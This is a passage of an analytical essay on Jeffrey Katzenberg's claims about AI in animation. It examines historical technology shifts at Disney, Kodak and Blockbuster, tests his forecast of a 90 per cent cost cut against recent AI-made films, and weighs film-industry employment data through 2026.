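CAPS eliminated most of the work of cel painters and camera operators, but animators kept drawing in pencil, and Disney soon employed more of them. As the films made money, its feature animation staff grew from a few hundred in the mid-1980s to about 2,200 in 1999. This is the most encouraging of Katzenberg's examples for today's animators, but that is because CAPS didn't automate the animators' drawing.

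The change to computer animation does not support the letter. *Toy Story* (1995) and *Shrek* (2001) were huge hits, while Disney's hand-drawn *Treasure Planet* (2002) and DreamWorks' *Sinbad* (2003) lost large sums. Executives at both studios concluded that audiences wanted computer animation. Disney cut its staff to about 600 by 2004 and closed its studios in Paris, Tokyo and Orlando. The Orlando closure alone eliminated about 250 jobs. Disney's last two hand-drawn features were *The Princess and the Frog* (2009) and *Winnie the Pooh* (2011).

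Both studios trained some of their artists to use computers. An animator who knew how to make a character hesitate or sulk could learn to do it by posing a digital model instead of drawing. Prospects were worse for clean-up artists, who traced the animators' rough drawings into finished lines, and for inbetweeners, who drew the frames between poses. These trades employed a large part of the drawing staff, but computer animation left little work for them, because the computer calculates the in-between frames and there are no lines to clean up.

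Neither Disney nor DreamWorks seems to have published how many artists retrained and how many left the business. Disney shed nearly three-quarters of its animation staff in five years, which gives a rough idea of the scale, though some of those people weren't artists and others found work elsewhere. Meanwhile, computer animation was hiring. DreamWorks Animation grew from a little over 1,000 employees in 2004 to more than 2,000 in 2012, and Pixar expanded as well. Animation as a whole probably recovered the jobs within a decade, but many of the new ones went to people who had trained on computers from the start. The new jobs weren't secure either. DreamWorks announced about 350 layoffs in 2013 and another 500 in 2015.

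Technology alone didn't displace the artists who drew by hand. Disney's hand-drawn *Lilo & Stitch* made good money in 2002, and several of the hand-drawn films that failed had weak stories, which computer animation wouldn't have fixed. Executives, including Katzenberg, decided to stop making hand-drawn films when they could have kept making a few. An artist who reads that AI is "not going away" might reasonably ask how much of what happens next will also depend on people's decisions.

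### Kodak and Blockbuster, Apple and Netflix

Katzenberg's four companies don't divide neatly into those that resisted technology and those that embraced it, and Kodak is especially hard to classify. Its engineer Steven Sasson built a digital camera in 1975. Kodak's managers were slow to develop the idea because film earned most of the company's profits, but by 2005 Kodak was selling more digital cameras in the United States than any rival. Digital cameras earned far less than film, however, and people then began taking photographs with their phones. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

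Blockbuster's managers turned down a chance to buy Netflix in 2000, reportedly for $50 million. Four years later the company started its own DVD-by-post rental service, and from 2006 it let customers exchange the discs at Blockbuster shops. The exchanges were popular and worried Netflix, but they were expensive. Blockbuster also had heavy debts, and its chief executive was in a long dispute with the investor Carl Icahn. A new chief executive took over in 2007 and put the shops first again. Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy in September 2010.

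Netflix is a good example. It began renting DVDs by post in 1998 and introduced streaming in 2007, knowing that streaming would eventually destroy the postal business. Apple was more selective than the letter implies. It released the iPod in 2001, after other companies had released digital music players, and opened its music shop in 2003, once the record labels had agreed to terms. It also kept Adobe's Flash off the iPhone, even though Flash was then the standard software for web video, and the iPhone did very well without it.

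A better example comes from Disney's history. In the early 1980s, before Katzenberg joined the studio, the animator John Lasseter proposed a computer-animated film there. His bosses had other priorities, and the studio fired him. He later directed *Toy Story* at Pixar, which Disney bought in 2006 for about $7.4 billion. The University of Oxford describes Disney's animation studio as having been on "the brink of irrelevance" before Pixar rescued it. This supports the claim that a studio can suffer from ignoring a new technology, though Disney had enough money to recover by buying Pixar.

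The outcomes of all these examples are already known. Testing whether resisting technology leads to failure would also require counting the companies that embraced a technology and failed, and those that refused one and survived. Katzenberg could have cited his own failures with 3D and then phone video, both of which he embraced enthusiastically. Studio Ghibli in Japan kept making hand-drawn features and survived, winning an Academy Award for one in 2024. The examples from the arts have a similar bias, because sound and computers enlarged film, whereas the painting of portrait miniatures nearly vanished after photography arrived in the nineteenth century.

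Even if the lesson about companies were sound, it wouldn't carry over easily to workers. Kodak could have survived by switching successfully to another business, but the people who coated its film would still have lost their jobs. Similarly, liking streaming didn't make a Blockbuster shop assistant's job any safer. Blockbuster had more than 80,000 employees at its height in 2004, while Netflix had about 2,000 in 2010.

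The lesson does apply to some workers, but how much embracing a technology helps them depends largely on whether it leaves them work to do. A Disney animator who learned to use a computer in 2002 had a better chance of staying in the business than one who refused, because computer animation still needed animators. The same willingness to learn would have done little for an inbetweener.

### The Luddites

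Pearl objects to Katzenberg's remark that the pit musicians weren't Luddites, and quotes a speech Lord Byron made in 1812, as Parliament prepared to make frame-breaking punishable by death. Byron blamed the violence on "circumstances of the most unparalleled distress" and called the framebreakers a "once honest and industrious" body of people. By that account, the Luddites had much in common with the musicians.

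The best defense of Katzenberg is that the Luddites lost. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813, and manufacturers went on installing machines. If even a disciplined and selective campaign couldn't keep the machines out, the Luddites support his claim that workers can't stop a technology. He also meant his remark as a compliment to the musicians.

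This answer is right about the outcome, but it leaves out why the Luddites broke machines. British law at the time made it a crime for workers to band together to demand higher wages. The framework knitters of the Midlands asked Parliament to regulate their trade instead, and the House of Lords rejected their bill in 1812. They had very few lawful ways to get the kind of terms Katzenberg recommends. We can learn little from their defeat about what happens to people who can bargain and also choose to resist, as the musicians did in 1942.

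### How generative AI differs

The biggest difference between AI and Katzenberg's other examples is that developers train AI models on existing work, including work by people the models may replace. Sound film didn't depend on recordings of the pit orchestras it put out of work, and CAPS wasn't trained on the cel painters' work. The closest comparison is Sousa, who complained that companies were making money from his compositions. A film artist today may be in the position of both Sousa and the pit musicians, if a model trained on her work replaces her. That gives her a stronger claim to payment than the musicians had in 1927.

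Deciding what the payment should be for is harder. A piano roll reproduced one song, so a factory could count its rolls and send the composer two cents for each. A video model learns a little from each of an enormous number of works, and usually nobody can tell which ones contributed to a given clip. Developers could pay for each work they train on or share part of their revenue, but either way somebody would have to decide what a drawing or a second of film is worth. Courts are also considering a version of the question from 1908. They have to decide whether a model contains copies of the pictures it was trained on when it consists of numbers that nobody can read as a picture.

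Many film artists would get nothing from a law like Sousa's. Sousa was a composer with royalties to protect, but a studio animator's work is usually made for hire, so her employer owns the copyright. Congress also wrote that principle into the 1909 Act. A royalty on AI training would go to Disney or DreamWorks, and the animator would get a share only if her union contract gave her one.

Artists may also have less leverage than the musicians had in 1942. Record companies could keep selling their old recordings for a while, but couldn't make new songs from them. A developer with a large collection of films and drawings can train a model on it to make new pictures, even if every artist in Hollywood stops cooperating. The developer would still lose access to new work and to artists' help in designing the tools. How much this loss matters depends on how much new human work future models need,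 which nobody knows yet.

Generative AI also affects more kinds of work at once. Sound replaced pit musicians but not screenwriters, and CAPS replaced cel painters but not animators. AI companies now sell tools for writing, drawing, animation, voices and music. A hand-drawn animator who lost her job in 2003 could retrain for computer animation, which was growing. If AI takes over much of computer animation, it may take over related trades at the same time, making it harder for her to switch again.

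## Has AI cut the cost of animation by 90 per cent?

In 2023 Katzenberg predicted that within three years an animated film would need less than a tenth of the work it used to. The three years ended in November 2026. AI has made some animation tasks much quicker, and small teams have used it to make whole features for very little money. But no studio is known to have released a film comparable to *Shrek* or *Kung Fu Panda* with a tenth of the usual labour or budget.

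### What the forecast measured

Katzenberg made the forecast on 9 November 2023, on a panel at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum in Singapore. In the "good old days", he said, "it took 500 artists five years to make a world-class animated movie." He then said, as quoted by Cartoon Brew, "I don't think it will take 10% of that three years from now."

Katzenberg was talking about artists and years, but journalists soon turned this into a forecast about money. TheWrap's headline was *Jeffrey Katzenberg Says Animated Films Costs Could Plummet 90% With AI*, and Bloomberg's also mentioned costs. The Peninsula reprinted Bloomberg's report as *AI will cut cost of animated films by 90%, Jeff Katzenberg says* (2023), with a slightly different quotation that left out the figure of five years. When Lang covered the letter in 2026, he described the forecast as a cut of up to 90% in both time and cost.

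"10% of that" most likely means a tenth of the total labour. Five hundred artists working for five years is 2,500 artist-years, and a tenth of that is 250. A studio could use 50 artists for five years, 100 for two and a half years, or all 500 for six months. Katzenberg probably didn't mean that the crew and the schedule would each shrink by 90%, because 50 artists would then have to finish the film in six months, which is 25 artist-years, a cut of 99%.

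Even 250 artist-years is a generous target, because his baseline looks too high. If an artist costs a studio $120,000 a year in pay and benefits, 2,500 artist-years come to $300 million, which is more than the entire budget of almost any animated film. Few of the 500 artists stay for all five years, since story artists start early and most lighting artists join near the end. A big film probably takes closer to 1,000 artist-years, so a 90 per cent cut would leave 100.

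In his forecast, Katzenberg compared future films with world-class films like those he had made, so a cheap film supports the forecast only if it is about as good.

### Where the money goes

A 90% cut in artists' labour wouldn't make an animated film 90% cheaper, because the budget also covers other people and equipment. Wages are the largest cost of an animated feature, but studios rarely publish itemised budgets, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a film costs $150 million, of which $90 million pays the artists and technicians who design, animate and light it. Another $30 million pays the writers, director, producers, voice cast and composer, and the last $30 million covers computers, software and offices. If AI removed 90% of the artists' work and changed nothing else, the studio would save $81 million, or 54% of the budget. If it then spent $100 million on marketing, as studios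 often do for a big release, the saving would be about a third of the combined bill.

Generative AI helps most with tasks where somebody has already decided what the result should look like, or where a rough result will do. A visual development artist can have an image model paint dozens of versions of a castle in an afternoon, then develop the best one by hand. Netflix and Japan's WIT Studio used image generation for all the backgrounds in *The Dog & The Boy*, a three-minute film from 2023, and Netflix presented this as help for an industry short of workers, according to Fortune (2023). In layout, a video model can turn storyboards into a rough moving version of a scene, so the director can try camera angles before anyone builds the set.

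AI can draw the in-between frames of hand-drawn animation, but this saves little in computer animation, where ordinary software already does it. Lighting artists can preview a scene at dusk without waiting for a full render. Studios already use neural networks to clean up grainy frames, which reduces rendering time per frame. Effects artists can generate smoke or water that would otherwise need a slow physical simulation. For foreign releases, AI can imitate an actor's voice in another language and adjust the character's mouth to match.

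Hank Driskill, who heads computer graphics for feature animation at the effects company Cinesite, told VFX Voice that he saw efficiency gains "almost across the board". He expected tools to take over rotoscoping, in which artists trace around a figure frame by frame to separate it from the background. But rotoscoping is mostly done for live-action effects. Automating it helps an animation studio little, because the studio's computers can render each character separately.

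AI saves less time on the story. A model can draw storyboards quickly, but the director and writers still have to watch the rough film, work out what isn't working and try something else. If that takes two of a film's five years and AI doesn't shorten it, the schedule can't fall by more than 60%, even if every later stage takes no time. Performance is also hard to speed up, because an animator has to find the right gesture as well as produce it. Most of a marketing budget buys advertising space, which doesn't get cheaper when the trailer does.

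AI does seem to have produced savings of 90% on some individual tasks. In July 2025 Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos told investors that an AI-assisted shot of a collapsing building in the Argentine series *El Eternauta* was finished in a tenth of the time it would have taken with conventional effects tools. This was one sequence in a live-action series, and Netflix was reporting on its own work, but the percentage saved is the same as Katzenberg forecast for a whole film.

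### What AI films have cost

Film-makers can now produce a feature with AI for almost nothing. *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict*, an animated feature from 2024, had a budget of $405, according to eNCA's *OpenAI backs AI-animated film for Cannes debut*. Its quality is clearly below that of a DreamWorks film, so its budget is weak evidence about Katzenberg's forecast. Productions intended for cinemas provide better evidence.

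One of these is *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute action fantasy that the San Francisco company Higgsfield made to show off its AI video platform. Higgsfield told Screen Daily that the film cost less than $500,000 and that 15 directors, cinematographers and editors, most of them in Almaty, Kazakhstan, produced it in about two weeks. That is just over half a year of work for one person, not counting the script, which the film-makers had been developing for several years. Alex Mashrabov, the chief executive, said a comparable conventional film could cost around $50 million, which would make the saving 99%.

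All these numbers come from a company selling the tools. According to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*, computing took $400,000 of the budget, which leaves about $100,000 for the 15 film-makers and everything else. In *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film*, No Film School suspected that the total covered only the cost of generating the clips, or what a paying customer would have been charged for them. Creative Bloq also pointed out that the film premiered at a side event near the Cannes Film Festival, not at the festival itself, as some headlines claimed.

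The $50 million is the weakest number, because nobody ever planned to spend it. Most of the very large savings reported in the press have the same problem. *فيلم يحقق 78.5 مليون دولار وفورات تكلفة* (2026), in the United Arab Emirates newspaper Al Bayan, credits an independent two-hour fantasy with saving $78.5 million because it cost $1.5 million instead of a supposed $80 million. An independent director who could never have raised $80 million hasn't saved it. AI made the film possible, which is valuable but different from making an existing kind of film cheaper. In Dean (2026), *This AI tech founder wants to kill the $200m Movie*, Nikola Todorovic similarly claims a 95% cut in production costs, but he is describing what his own product, the AI tool Flow Studio, which he co-founded, can do.

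*Gods Don't Give Gifts* is a better test of labour. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) reported that the director, Zack London, used generative AI for every image in the film. The actors and the music are human. London said that about 31 people worked on the film and that the team put in 60-hour weeks for a year, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). If all 31 stayed for the whole year, that equals about 47 years of work at 40 hours a week. This is well under both 250 and 100 artist-years, but far more than *Hell Grind* supposedly took, which suggests that film-makers who care about the result still need a lot of time.

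Whether the film belongs in the comparison is less clear. Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, describes it as an anthology. An anthology can change characters and settings between stories, while a DreamWorks film has to keep the same ones going for an hour and a half. In November the Motion Picture Academy ruled the film ineligible for the animated feature Oscar because its rules define animation as a human craft. The producers haven't announced a budget. The film opened in one Los Angeles cinema on 4 December and goes into wide release on 22 January 2027, so it is too early to say how audiences will receive it.

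*Critterz*, a family film about woodland creatures, is closer to what Katzenberg had in mind. In 2025 its producers planned to make it in nine months for less than $30 million, using tools and computing from OpenAI, Cartoon Brew reported. According to The Decoder, artists would draw the characters, the team would feed the drawings into OpenAI's image and video models, and actors would record the voices. Two writers of *Paddington in Peru* worked on the script. eWeek's *Hollywood's Latest AI Experiment* quotes an interview in which James Richardson, one of the producers, called the project "a very ambitious massive experiment".

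The film was due at Cannes in May 2026, but OpenAI closed Sora that spring and the producers had to look for another AI company, a risk that a studio using its own artists and software doesn't face. They now plan to release it in the first quarter of 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Film 'Critterz' Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026). Production was already under way in September 2025, so the film would come out at least sixteen months after it was announced.

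Even the original plan for *Critterz* would not have cut costs by 90%. Its $30 million budget was 70 to 85% below the $100 million to $200 million that eWeek gives for many animated features. The budget may also leave out some of the cost of labour, because about 30 contributors are to share the profits, and people who expect a share sometimes accept lower wages. If those 30 were the whole crew and worked for nine months, they would do about 23 artist-years of work. That is less than 1% of Katzenberg's baseline, but the budget was still 15 to 30% of a big studio's.

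The big companies have published much less. According to Cartoon Brew's *Artificial Intelligence Archives*, Netflix was hiring in spring 2026 for INKubator, an animation studio built around generative AI that would start with shorts, and Amazon announced its first AI animation projects in May. Neither company seems to have released costs or crew sizes. The site also covered *Copán: La Leyenda*, an AI-made feature from Honduras that local critics attacked for its uncanny images.

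### How cheap conventional animation can be

The size of any saving depends on which film is used for comparison. Creative Bloq's *Will OpenAI's Critterz make or break AI filmmaking?* uses Pixar, whose films can cost around $200 million, and *KPop Demon Hunters*, Netflix's 2025 hit, at an estimated $100 million. These are among the more expensive choices. DreamWorks Animation made *The Wild Robot* (2024) for about $78 million and *Dog Man* (2025) for about $40 million. It kept *Dog Man* cheap by choosing a simple style and sending much of the work to an outside studio. *Critterz* would cost only a quarter less than *Dog Man*.

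The Latvian director Gints Zilbalodis went much further with *Flow* (2024), a computer-animated film about a cat in a flood. He made it in free software with a small team for about €3.5 million, without generative AI, and it won the Oscar for best animated feature. Its budget was roughly 98% below Pixar's. *Flow* has no dialogue, and its pictures are much less detailed than Pixar's, but it shows that a film-maker can spend less than 10% of a studio budget by designing the film differently. If an AI film costs $5 million, a fair comparison would be with what a careful director could have made for $5 million without AI.

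### From a cheap shot to a finished film

The higher of Runway's 2024 prices was about $1.20 for five seconds of video, so 95 minutes of clips would have cost less than $1,400. The computing bill for the 95-minute film *Hell Grind* was $400,000, almost 300 times as much. Newer models may cost more per second, but most of the difference comes from footage the film-makers threw away.

For the first 25 minutes, the team generated 16,181 clips of about 15 seconds each and kept 253 shots, or one for every 64 clips. If the rest of the film went the same way, the team made about 61,500 clips at roughly $6.50 each, and a finished shot cost a little over $400. That is still far less than the $100,000 per shot of a $150 million feature with 1,500 shots. The film-makers needed the patience to write the prompts, watch the results and choose among them.

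They discarded so much because a prompt gives a director poor control. Mashrabov compared the process to a slot machine, and said some shots with several characters needed hundreds of attempts before everyone stood in the right place. Creative Bloq reports that prompts often ran to 3,000 words and included instructions such as "no floating props". A film-maker working alone on a short has the same trouble. According to Dean's *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (2026), Kévin Mendiboure needed 3,229 generations and 242 hours, about six weeks of full-time work, to make *Catacombs*.

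Keeping characters consistent between shots is a separate difficulty. In computer animation, a character looks the same in every shot because each shot uses the same 3D model. A video model generates the character again for each shot, guided by a description or reference pictures, and small differences appear in details such as an ear or a coat button. Viewers may forgive them in a two-minute clip, but they are harder to ignore over a thousand shots, and someone has to find and fix each one.

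Revision is probably the greatest obstacle for a major studio. When a director asks for a slower blink, an animator can change only the eyelids. If the team generates the clip again with AI, the blink may improve but a hand that was right may go wrong. Making each version cheaper also encourages people to ask for more of them. If AI cuts the work on each version by 90% but the director asks for three times as many versions, the saving falls to 70%. AI tools that produce an editable 3D performance, as Cartwheel's aim to do, should make revision easier, but the studio still needs artists to model, light and finish the shot.

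Finally, cheaper clips don't reduce the cost of making sure a studio owns what it sells. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt doesn't by itself make someone the author of the resulting picture. A company that hopes to earn money from sequels and toys therefore has good reason to start from human drawings, as the *Critterz* team did, and to keep records of who made what. Its lawyers also have to check whether a model has reproduced somebody else's character, and distributors usually want insurance against infringement claims.

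Past improvements in technology also give reason to doubt that studios will keep all the savings. Jim Blinn, a pioneer of computer graphics, observed that frames take about as long to render as they always did, because artists use faster computers to make more elaborate pictures. *Toy Story* cost about $30 million in 1995, and *Toy Story 4* cost about $200 million in 2019, even though computers were thousands of times faster by then. Pixar could have remade the first film very cheaply, but audiences had come to expect fur, rain and crowds. If every studio uses AI, audiences may expect a world-class film to be richer than it was in 2023, which would use up part of the saving.

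### What Skydance expects to save

On 9 November 2026, three years to the day after Katzenberg's forecast, Skydance told its shareholders that it would cut its annual costs by at least $6 billion within three years. The company had just bought Warner Bros. Discovery for $111 billion and owed $87 billion. Lang (2026), in *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden*, sets out where the savings are to come from:

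| Area | Annual saving | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate operations | $2.2 billion | Merging departments, cutting duplicate jobs and office space, using AI for administration |
| Technology | $1.4 billion | Merging streaming and computer systems and their teams, using AI to write code |
| Outside contractors and suppliers | $1.4 billion | Using fewer suppliers and negotiating cheaper contracts |
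| Marketing | $1 billion | Combining campaigns and spending less on promotion |

AI appears in two of the four areas, which together account for $3.6 billion, and in both it comes alongside ordinary merger cuts. A merged company needs only one payroll department, for example, with or without AI. Skydance hasn't said how much of the saving it attributes to AI.

None of the $6 billion comes from making films more cheaply with AI. David Ellison, the chief executive, said that AI would make production faster and cheaper and would change film-making more than computer graphics did in the 1990s, but he indicated that the company's forecasts don't yet include those savings. He has a strong incentive to impress investors who are worried about the debt, so if he were confident that AI would soon cut the cost of a film by 90%, he would probably have included at least some of the savings in the forecasts.

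Even without AI, the merger could also reduce what Skydance spends on animation. The company now owns Paramount Animation, Skydance Animation and Warner Bros. Pictures Animation, and Taylor (2026) asks in *What's Going on With Skydance's Animation Studios?* whether all three can coexist. If Skydance closes one, its animation costs will fall sharply, but that would not be evidence for Katzenberg's claim.

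### Was Katzenberg right?

Read literally, Katzenberg's forecast was wrong. By 9 November 2026, nobody had released a world-class animated film that AI had cut to 250 artist-years or less. The forecast was even further off as a claim about money, since even the planned budget for *Critterz* was less than 90% below those of the most expensive studio films. Lang counts the forecast among Katzenberg's misses, though Katzenberg repeated it in the letter.

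Katzenberg was right that AI would make animation cheaper, and his 90 per cent figure was closer to the truth for small films than for large ones. In 2023 video models produced a few seconds of wobbling footage. Three years later, 31 people could make a feature for cinemas in a year. Katzenberg also said on the Singapore panel that writing prompts would become a creative skill, and the directors of *Hell Grind* worked by writing prompts.

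Most of the big animated films of 2026 went into development before the current video models existed, so they could hardly have shown a 90% saving. On a more charitable reading of the deadline, Katzenberg may have meant that a studio starting work in November 2026 would need only a tenth of the old effort. A full crew of 500 would then finish a big animated film in May 2027, while a crew of 100 would take until spring 2029. Katzenberg's planned animation studio could test this if it publishes its crew lists and budgets along with its films.

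## Would cheaper films mean more films and more jobs?

In the letter, as quoted by Geo News, Katzenberg expects lower costs to bring more films, bolder studios and "more seats at the table". Two days later he told Waxman that there would also be more jobs. But more films don't guarantee more jobs. A studio that doubled its output but needed only a fifth as many artists for each film would employ 60% fewer artists. Lang raised this problem when he complained that Katzenberg hardly explains how the gains would become work for the people AI displaces.

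### How many more films would it take?

The forecast that Cartoon Brew reported in 2023 was that an animated film would soon need less than a tenth of the old labour. If so, studios would have to make at least ten times as many films to employ the same number of artists. A studio system that releases a dozen big animated features a year would have to release at least 120, or more than two a week. If AI only halved the labour, 24 a year would be enough.

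Whether anyone would pay for the extra films depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. At an elasticity of 1, buyers spend the same total whatever the price, so they buy ten times as many films when each one costs a tenth as much. When the price falls, total spending falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The relevant price is what a studio or streaming service pays for a finished film, because cinemas charge about the same for a ticket to a cheap film as to an expensive one.

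If the cost of a film falls to a fraction *c* of what it was, and the elasticity is *e*, the number of films grows by a factor of *c* to the power of −*e*. Multiplying that factor by the fraction of the original labour each film still needs gives employment relative to its old level. If cost and labour per film both fall by 90%, the number of jobs for artists stays the same when the elasticity is 1.

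But cost would fall by much less than labour. In the invented budget used earlier, cutting the artists' labour by 90% reduces the combined cost of production and marketing by only 32%. The table compares the two cases, with the number of films and the amount of artists' work both starting at 100.

| Elasticity | Films, if cost falls 90% | Artists' work | Films, if cost falls 32% | Artists' work |
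|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 316 | 32 | 122 | 12 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 148 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 3,162 | 316 | 180 | 18 |

In the 32% case, the elasticity would have to be almost 6 for artists to keep their jobs, or about 3 if marketing costs are left out. Nobody has seen the price of big animated films fall this far, so the true elasticity is a guess, but 6 would be extraordinarily high for almost anything people buy.

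In the same calculation, people whose work AI doesn't reduce do better. At an elasticity of 1, studios would make 48% more films, so writers, directors, voice actors and composers would have 48% more work, while the artists would have 85% less. Since the artists started with three-quarters of the wages in this example, the total wage bill for the two groups would fall by about half.

Katzenberg could reply that feature films are the wrong thing to count. If animation became very cheap, people might buy it for uses that barely exist now, such as a series made for one school or small town. He may have such uses in mind when he promises "entirely new forms of storytelling." That's a fair reply, since demand for new products is hard to predict, but his streaming service Quibi also offered a new form of storytelling, and it failed.

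### Can audiences keep up?

Americans watch about two and a half hours of television a day, according to the government's time-use survey. Watching ten times as much would take 25 hours a day, so a tenfold rise in output would necessarily mean a much smaller audience for the average film.

A film that costs a tenth as much can break even with a tenth of the viewers, so a director could make something just for people who love beekeeping or Byzantine history. But viewers still have to hear about it, and advertising space might become more expensive if 120 films compete for the attention that a dozen used to get. Cinemas also have a fixed number of screens, and studios all want to release their family films during the school holidays. Streaming services have room for any number of titles, but only a few fit on the first screen a subscriber sees.

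AI has already increased supply more in music than in film. Deezer (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported that the French streaming service was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October, and that they made up more than half of all uploads on peak days. They accounted for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically bots playing tracks to collect royalties. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which holds their share down. A song generated in a minute is also a poor stand-in for a film that 31 people worked on for a year. Still, the supply of music grew enormously with very little growth in the audience for AI tracks.

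Katzenberg's argument about risk is stronger. In *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, the producer Woods (2026) asks what AI could put on screen "that we couldn't put there before". Woods produced *Kids* (1995), a cheap and frank film about New York teenagers that no studio would have made for $100 million. The horror company Blumhouse has built a business on the same idea, keeping budgets low, giving directors a lot of freedom and accepting that some films will fail. *Get Out* (2017) cost about $4.5 million and took more than $250 million.

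Lower production costs may not make a big studio behave like Blumhouse. If it still spends $100 million promoting each film, a flop remains very expensive, and another sequel is the safest choice. The studio may also need the savings for other things, such as debt. Skydance, for instance, has to pay its lenders before it can spend any savings on films by unknown directors.

### What has happened to film jobs?

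The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) has the best monthly count of American film jobs. The count covers people on the payrolls of companies that produce films, television and video.

| Month | Production jobs | Events |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 289,100 | Highest month of the streaming boom |
| April 2023 | 251,800 | Last month before the writers' strike |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | Writers back at work, actors still on strike |
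| February 2024 | 232,800 | Partial recovery |
| November 2024 | 196,800 | Studios ordering fewer shows |
| February 2026 | 185,200 (preliminary) | Latest month in the series |

Production lost 36% of its jobs in a little over three years. Almost nine-tenths of that loss had happened by November 2024, when video models could produce only short clips with obvious faults. Employment then stayed between 185,000 and 201,000 for more than a year while the models improved rapidly. If AI had been the main cause, the losses should have come later and got worse.

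Payroll figures leave out many freelancers, and film relies heavily on them. *Employment for Information*, an annual index in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, includes the self-employed as well as cinema staff. It fell from 100.0 in 2022 to 85.3 in 2024, and then only to 84.1 in 2025. So freelance work didn't make up for the lost payroll jobs, but the decline slowed in this index too.

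Later figures are available only for a broader category that also includes cinemas, distributors and the recording industry. TheWrap's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March* (2026) reports 337,400 jobs in March 2026, down from 350,700 a year before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* gives a preliminary estimate of 328,400 for October. It also gives an unemployment rate of 19.3% for that month, up from 7.9% in July, but the rate jumps around from month to month and comes from a household survey that reaches few film workers. The job count is a safer guide, and its slow fall contradicts the idea that AI has already brought a hiring boom.

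According to the same agency's productivity figures, the output of the film and music industries rose by 3.7% in 2023 while their labour fell by 14.8%. The strikes are the most likely reason, since studios could keep selling films they had already finished. AI could also allow output to rise while labour falls, and for longer.

Filming in Los Angeles has fallen as well. FilmLA, which issues the city's film permits, counts shoot days, each of which is one crew filming for up to 24 hours. It recorded 19,694 in 2025, 16.1% fewer than in 2024 (FilmLA, *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it recorded 4,171, 4.8% fewer than in the same quarter of 2025. Fuster (2026), in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*, puts that total nearly 29% below the five-year average, while the local site MyNewsLA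 puts it about 38.5% below.

These figures don't directly measure animation jobs, because animators don't need permits to work at a desk. The closest official data group animators with effects artists, and median pay for the combined group was $102,030 in May 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects little or no change in the group's size between 2025 and 2035, with about 4,200 openings a year. If the total stays flat, those openings must come from people retiring or leaving the trade. The bureau evidently expects neither Katzenberg's growth nor a 90% drop in jobs.

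### How much of this is AI?

The fall began before the strikes and before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Between October 2022 and January 2023 production lost 55,700 jobs. Streaming services had spent several years ordering far more programmes than they could sell at a profit, and in 2022 investors lost patience. The number of scripted series for American adults fell from 599 in 2022 to 516 in 2023, according to a widely used count by the cable network FX. The boom supports one part of Katzenberg's argument, because more shows brought more jobs while each show needed as many people as before.

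Then the writers went on strike in May 2023 and the actors in July. The strikes eliminated 45,000 jobs, according to TheWrap's *Entertainment and Media Jobs Decline in March, Despite Overall Gains Nationwide*. Many of those jobs came back after the actors settled in November, but production never returned to its April 2023 level. Mergers have also reduced the number of companies that might buy a project, and each merger brings cuts, as Skydance's will.

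Studios have been sending work abroad as well, and animation is easy to send. Lew Morton, an executive producer of *Beavis and Butt-Head*, told LAist that his team makes rough filmed storyboards in America and sends them to companies overseas to animate. By 2024 thousands of American animators were struggling to find work, according to TheWrap's *Animation Anger*, in which the director Mike Rianda described guild members "on the brink of homelessness". The Animation Guild explains the slump in Action Network's *show your support for tags contract negotiations*, a letter for supporters to send to studio executives. The letter blames bad decisions in the streaming wars, cancelled projects and outsourcing before mentioning generative AI as something studios were starting to invest in. The guild had good reason to blame AI, since it was about to bargain over it, so listing other causes first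 suggests that it thought they mattered more.

Relocation within the United States can't explain much of the decline. Film and music jobs in New York City fell from 55,400 in 2022 to 44,200 in 2025, according to FRED's *All Employees*. Fuster also mentions that production spending fell internationally.

California has tried to counter the loss of film jobs with subsidies. In July 2025 it raised its annual film tax credit from $330 million to $750 million and opened it to more kinds of animation. The California Governor's Office (2026) counts 21,504 cast and crew jobs on the first 147 productions to receive it. Some of these jobs moved from elsewhere. The CBS drama *Tracker*, for example, came to Los Angeles from British Columbia, according to *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (MyNewsLA, 2026). Subsidised projects made up 40.3% of scripted filming on location in the third quarter, nearly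 twice their share a year earlier. If film jobs in California recover in 2027, the tax credit will be a more obvious explanation than cheap AI.

AI may already be affecting work in advertising. A thirty-second advert is short enough for today's video models, and Creatify, a company WndrCo has invested in, sells software to make them. Commercial shoots in Los Angeles fell by 21.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FilmLA's *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production* (2026), and by 15.9% in the third. But California's tax credit doesn't cover adverts, so producers also have good reason to film them somewhere cheaper. Shoots for online content grew by 16.3% in the third quarter, partly because of vertical series for phones. These shoots provide additional jobs, but FilmLA describes them as smaller and less complex, so each probably employs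 fewer people.

### An earlier forecast

In January 2024 the consultancy CVL Economics published *Future Unscripted*, a forecast of AI's effect on entertainment jobs. The Animation Guild and other artists' groups had commissioned it. CVL surveyed 300 executives and managers in late 2023, and three-quarters of them said that generative AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or merge jobs in their divisions. CVL estimated from the survey that AI would disrupt about 204,000 entertainment jobs within three years. About 118,500 of these were in film, television and animation, or 21.4% of all jobs in those industries.

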